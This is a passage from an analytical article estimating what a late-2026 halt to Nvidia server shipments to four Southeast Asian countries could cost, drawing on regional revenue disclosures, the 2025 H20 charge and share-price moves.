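| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Nvidia's total revenue is $130.5 billion on either basis. On the old basis, Singapore looked like its second-largest market, with 18 per cent of revenue, but Nvidia said in the same annual report that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent. Most of the Singapore revenue seems to have come from American customers.

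The figure for China is almost $8 billion higher on the new basis, so customers headquartered in China must have had many of their purchases billed to addresses elsewhere. That isn't evidence of diversion, because Nvidia could sell them gaming chips and some weaker AI chips without a licence at the time.

For the year to January 2026, Nvidia attributed 69 per cent of its revenue to customers headquartered in the United States, 20 per cent to those in Taiwan and 9 per cent to those in China. The remaining 2 per cent, or $4.3 billion, came from the rest of the world. Direct sales to companies from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia are counted in that 2 per cent. Those companies' purchases through server makers are counted in the American and Taiwanese figures, and outsiders cannot separate them.

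Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, up 72 per cent and nearly half of what the whole company sold in roughly the same period. The figure counts sales made by the subsidiary, which TechSpot notes also handles some of the revenue from Taiwan and China, so it is a poor measure of shipments to Southeast Asia.

The change of method, which came a few months after the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, has made people suspicious. An audit expert called the timing "curious" in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (Slashdot, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times story, says the change obscures the Singapore business. Nvidia could reply that the old figure was also misleading, since almost none of the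 goods went to Singapore.

Nvidia has also stopped publishing its estimate of where data-centre equipment bought by Taiwanese customers ends up, according to PlayGround.ru's *Выручка NVIDIA от тайваньских клиентов достигла $30 млрд за квартал*. That is a greater loss for anyone trying to measure the halt, because these customers accounted for $30.3 billion in the latest quarter, more than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue.

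### A range for the stopped sales

A rough estimate needs four numbers:

stopped sales = weekly data-centre sales × share bound for the four countries × share of that for buyers without an American parent × weeks

A fairly reliable estimate of Nvidia's data-centre sales is about $8.6 billion a week, based on its forecast for the current quarter and the assumption that data centres keep their 93 per cent share of revenue.

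The share of Nvidia's data-centre sales bound for the four countries is a guess, but electricity use helps show which shares are plausible. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs about $5 million and draws about 120 kilowatts. At those figures, 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales would fill about 215 megawatts of new capacity a year, 5 per cent about 540 megawatts, and 10 per cent about 1,070 megawatts. Malaysia's data centres, built up over years and including ordinary servers, have a total running capacity of about 1,400 megawatts, so 10 per cent looks like a generous upper limit. The share may also have fallen since Nvidia shortened its list of approved Asian buyers in July.

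The estimate leaves out orders from American companies because they need no country licence. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all building in the region, but industry estimates attribute about half of Malaysia's capacity to the Chinese market. The American share of orders is 60 per cent in the low case, 40 per cent in the middle case and 25 per cent in the high case.

The stop could last four weeks if BIS and the sellers quickly agree on a procedure. A nine-week stop would run from 26 November to about the end of Nvidia's quarter. A 26-week stop would match the six-month delay that Malaysian bankers feared.

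| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data-centre sales bound for the four countries | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Part of that for American buyers | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Sales stopped each week | $0.07 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.65 billion |
| Length of the stop | 4 weeks | 9 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Total | $0.3 billion | $2.3 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Of which in the quarter to 31 January | $0.3 billion | $2.3 billion | $5.8 billion |

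Nvidia's $130 billion sales forecast has a margin of plus or minus 3 per cent, or $3.9 billion. The lost sales in the low and middle cases are smaller than that, so Nvidia could still meet its forecast in either one. In the high case it would probably miss, unless other customers bought the equipment. If the halt also covers American buyers, the loss in the middle case rises to $3.9 billion, equal to the whole margin.

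The middle case also has a small effect on shareholders. At Nvidia's latest profit margin, $2.3 billion of sales brings in about $1.3 billion of profit. That is about five cents for each of the 24.1 billion shares outstanding in August (Nvidia, 2026), compared with earnings of $2.70 a share in the October quarter.

The estimate may also be wrong about when the loss would appear in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia generally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, and for many servers that customer is Dell, Supermicro or a Taiwanese assembler. A finished server that Dell can't send to Malaysia may contain chips that Nvidia has already counted as sold. Nvidia would then lose revenue only if Dell ordered fewer chips afterwards.

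No analyst is publicly known to have estimated the halt's cost to Nvidia. Before the November results, analysts planned to watch its Asian sales, particularly in Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia earnings in focus as Jensen Huang spy scandal* (2026). They also lacked regional data.

### Lost orders and delayed ones

Nvidia loses little if another customer takes the halted servers right away. That depends mainly on whether demand still exceeds supply, which it probably does. Dell's AI backlog is more than twice its AI orders for the latest quarter. Nvidia raised its supply commitments, which are largely promises to buy parts and manufacturing, from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. It probably wouldn't have done so if it expected to have unsold chips.

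The commitments are also a risk, because Nvidia has to pay its suppliers even if it loses customers, and $390 billion is three times its forecast revenue for the quarter. Nvidia can easily absorb the loss of a few projects in Johor while other buyers are waiting, but the loss would hurt much more if American cloud companies were cutting their spending at the same time.

A waiting customer who wants Aolani's racks may have nowhere suitable to install them until the summer. A Blackwell rack needs liquid cooling and a high-capacity power connection, and in many places data centres now wait longer for electricity than for chips.

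A long halt makes Blackwell racks harder to sell, because Nvidia has begun shipping racks of its next generation, Vera Rubin, to CoreWeave, Google and others. Blackwell racks are easy to sell in December 2026, but by summer 2027 customers may want a discount, and the server maker might have to bear part of the loss.

Even a successful resale doesn't replace the original customer's demand. If ByteDance gives up its Malaysian cluster, demand for Nvidia's chips falls by $2.5 billion. That wouldn't reduce Nvidia's sales while demand exceeds supply, but it would once supply caught up.

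### The H20 charge of 2025

Nvidia has been suddenly unable to deliver equipment before. In April 2025 the US government told it that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, for surplus stock and supplies it had promised to buy. By November 2025 it had sold only about $50 million of H20s under licences, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its filing.

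Nvidia reported in August 2025 that it had sold some of its H20 inventory to a customer outside China for about $650 million. But few customers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip when they could order better ones.

The servers that Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 should be much easier to sell elsewhere than the H20 was, since a Blackwell rack for Malaysia is essentially the same product as one for Texas. A charge on the scale of the H20 one therefore seems unlikely unless demand falls elsewhere too. The H20 case is more worrying as evidence about licences, because licensed sales replaced almost none of the lost business in the first seven months, though those sales were to China.

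Nvidia as a whole kept growing. Its revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter of the charge to $57.0 billion two quarters later.

### Share prices in November and December

The share price is a poor measure of what investors thought of the rule, because too much else happened around the same time. Nvidia published its results the day after the rule's release, once the market had closed. That evening its chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, a decision it reversed six days later. The board also set up a standing committee on national security and export controls, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

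AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an automated news summary, put the fall in Nvidia's shares after the results at about 13 per cent and mentioned an accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The 13 per cent figure is unconfirmed. Even if it is right, the fall can't reflect the halt, which the Financial Times reported several days later.

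The November rule alone would hardly justify a 13 per cent fall. If investors thought that Nvidia had permanently lost all its non-American buyers in the four countries and would never replace them, they would expect it to lose nearly 3 per cent of total revenue in the middle case and about 7 per cent in the high case. If profits fell in proportion, the company's value should fall by roughly the same percentages. For it to fall by 13 per cent, investors would also have to be worried about something else, such as the leadership, the investigations or stricter controls in other countries.

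Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the new committee would make Nvidia look safer but could, in the longer term, lead to "self-imposed restrictions" that make it lose its competitive edge. The reported halt came nine days after Nvidia announced the committee and might be an early example of such a restriction, or it might just be what the law required.

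American exchanges were closed for Thanksgiving, so investors could not trade on news of the halt until Friday 27 November, in a session that ended at 1 p.m. and usually has few traders. Dell's recent record orders and the charges against Supermicro's co-founder also make it hard to tell how the halt affected those two companies' shares. No analyst is known to have separated its effect on either company from the general movement of the market.

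The clearest fall in Nvidia's share price came on 4 December, when the company filed its quarterly report late and its shares dropped 7.8 per cent, according to Inquisitr. Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that senior managers had failed to report relationships as company policy required, and that staff had not passed on some complaints made to its hotline. It withdrew its earlier assurances about its financial controls, but said the weaknesses had not caused errors in past accounts.

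In the same notice, Nvidia said it was checking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with US rules. Second Order by TKN points out that this could move revenue between quarters or lead to fines. Nvidia has not said how many shipments it is checking. But its sales to Taiwanese customers in the October quarter were 13 times the sales that the halt would stop in the middle case, so even a small problem there could cost more than the halt.
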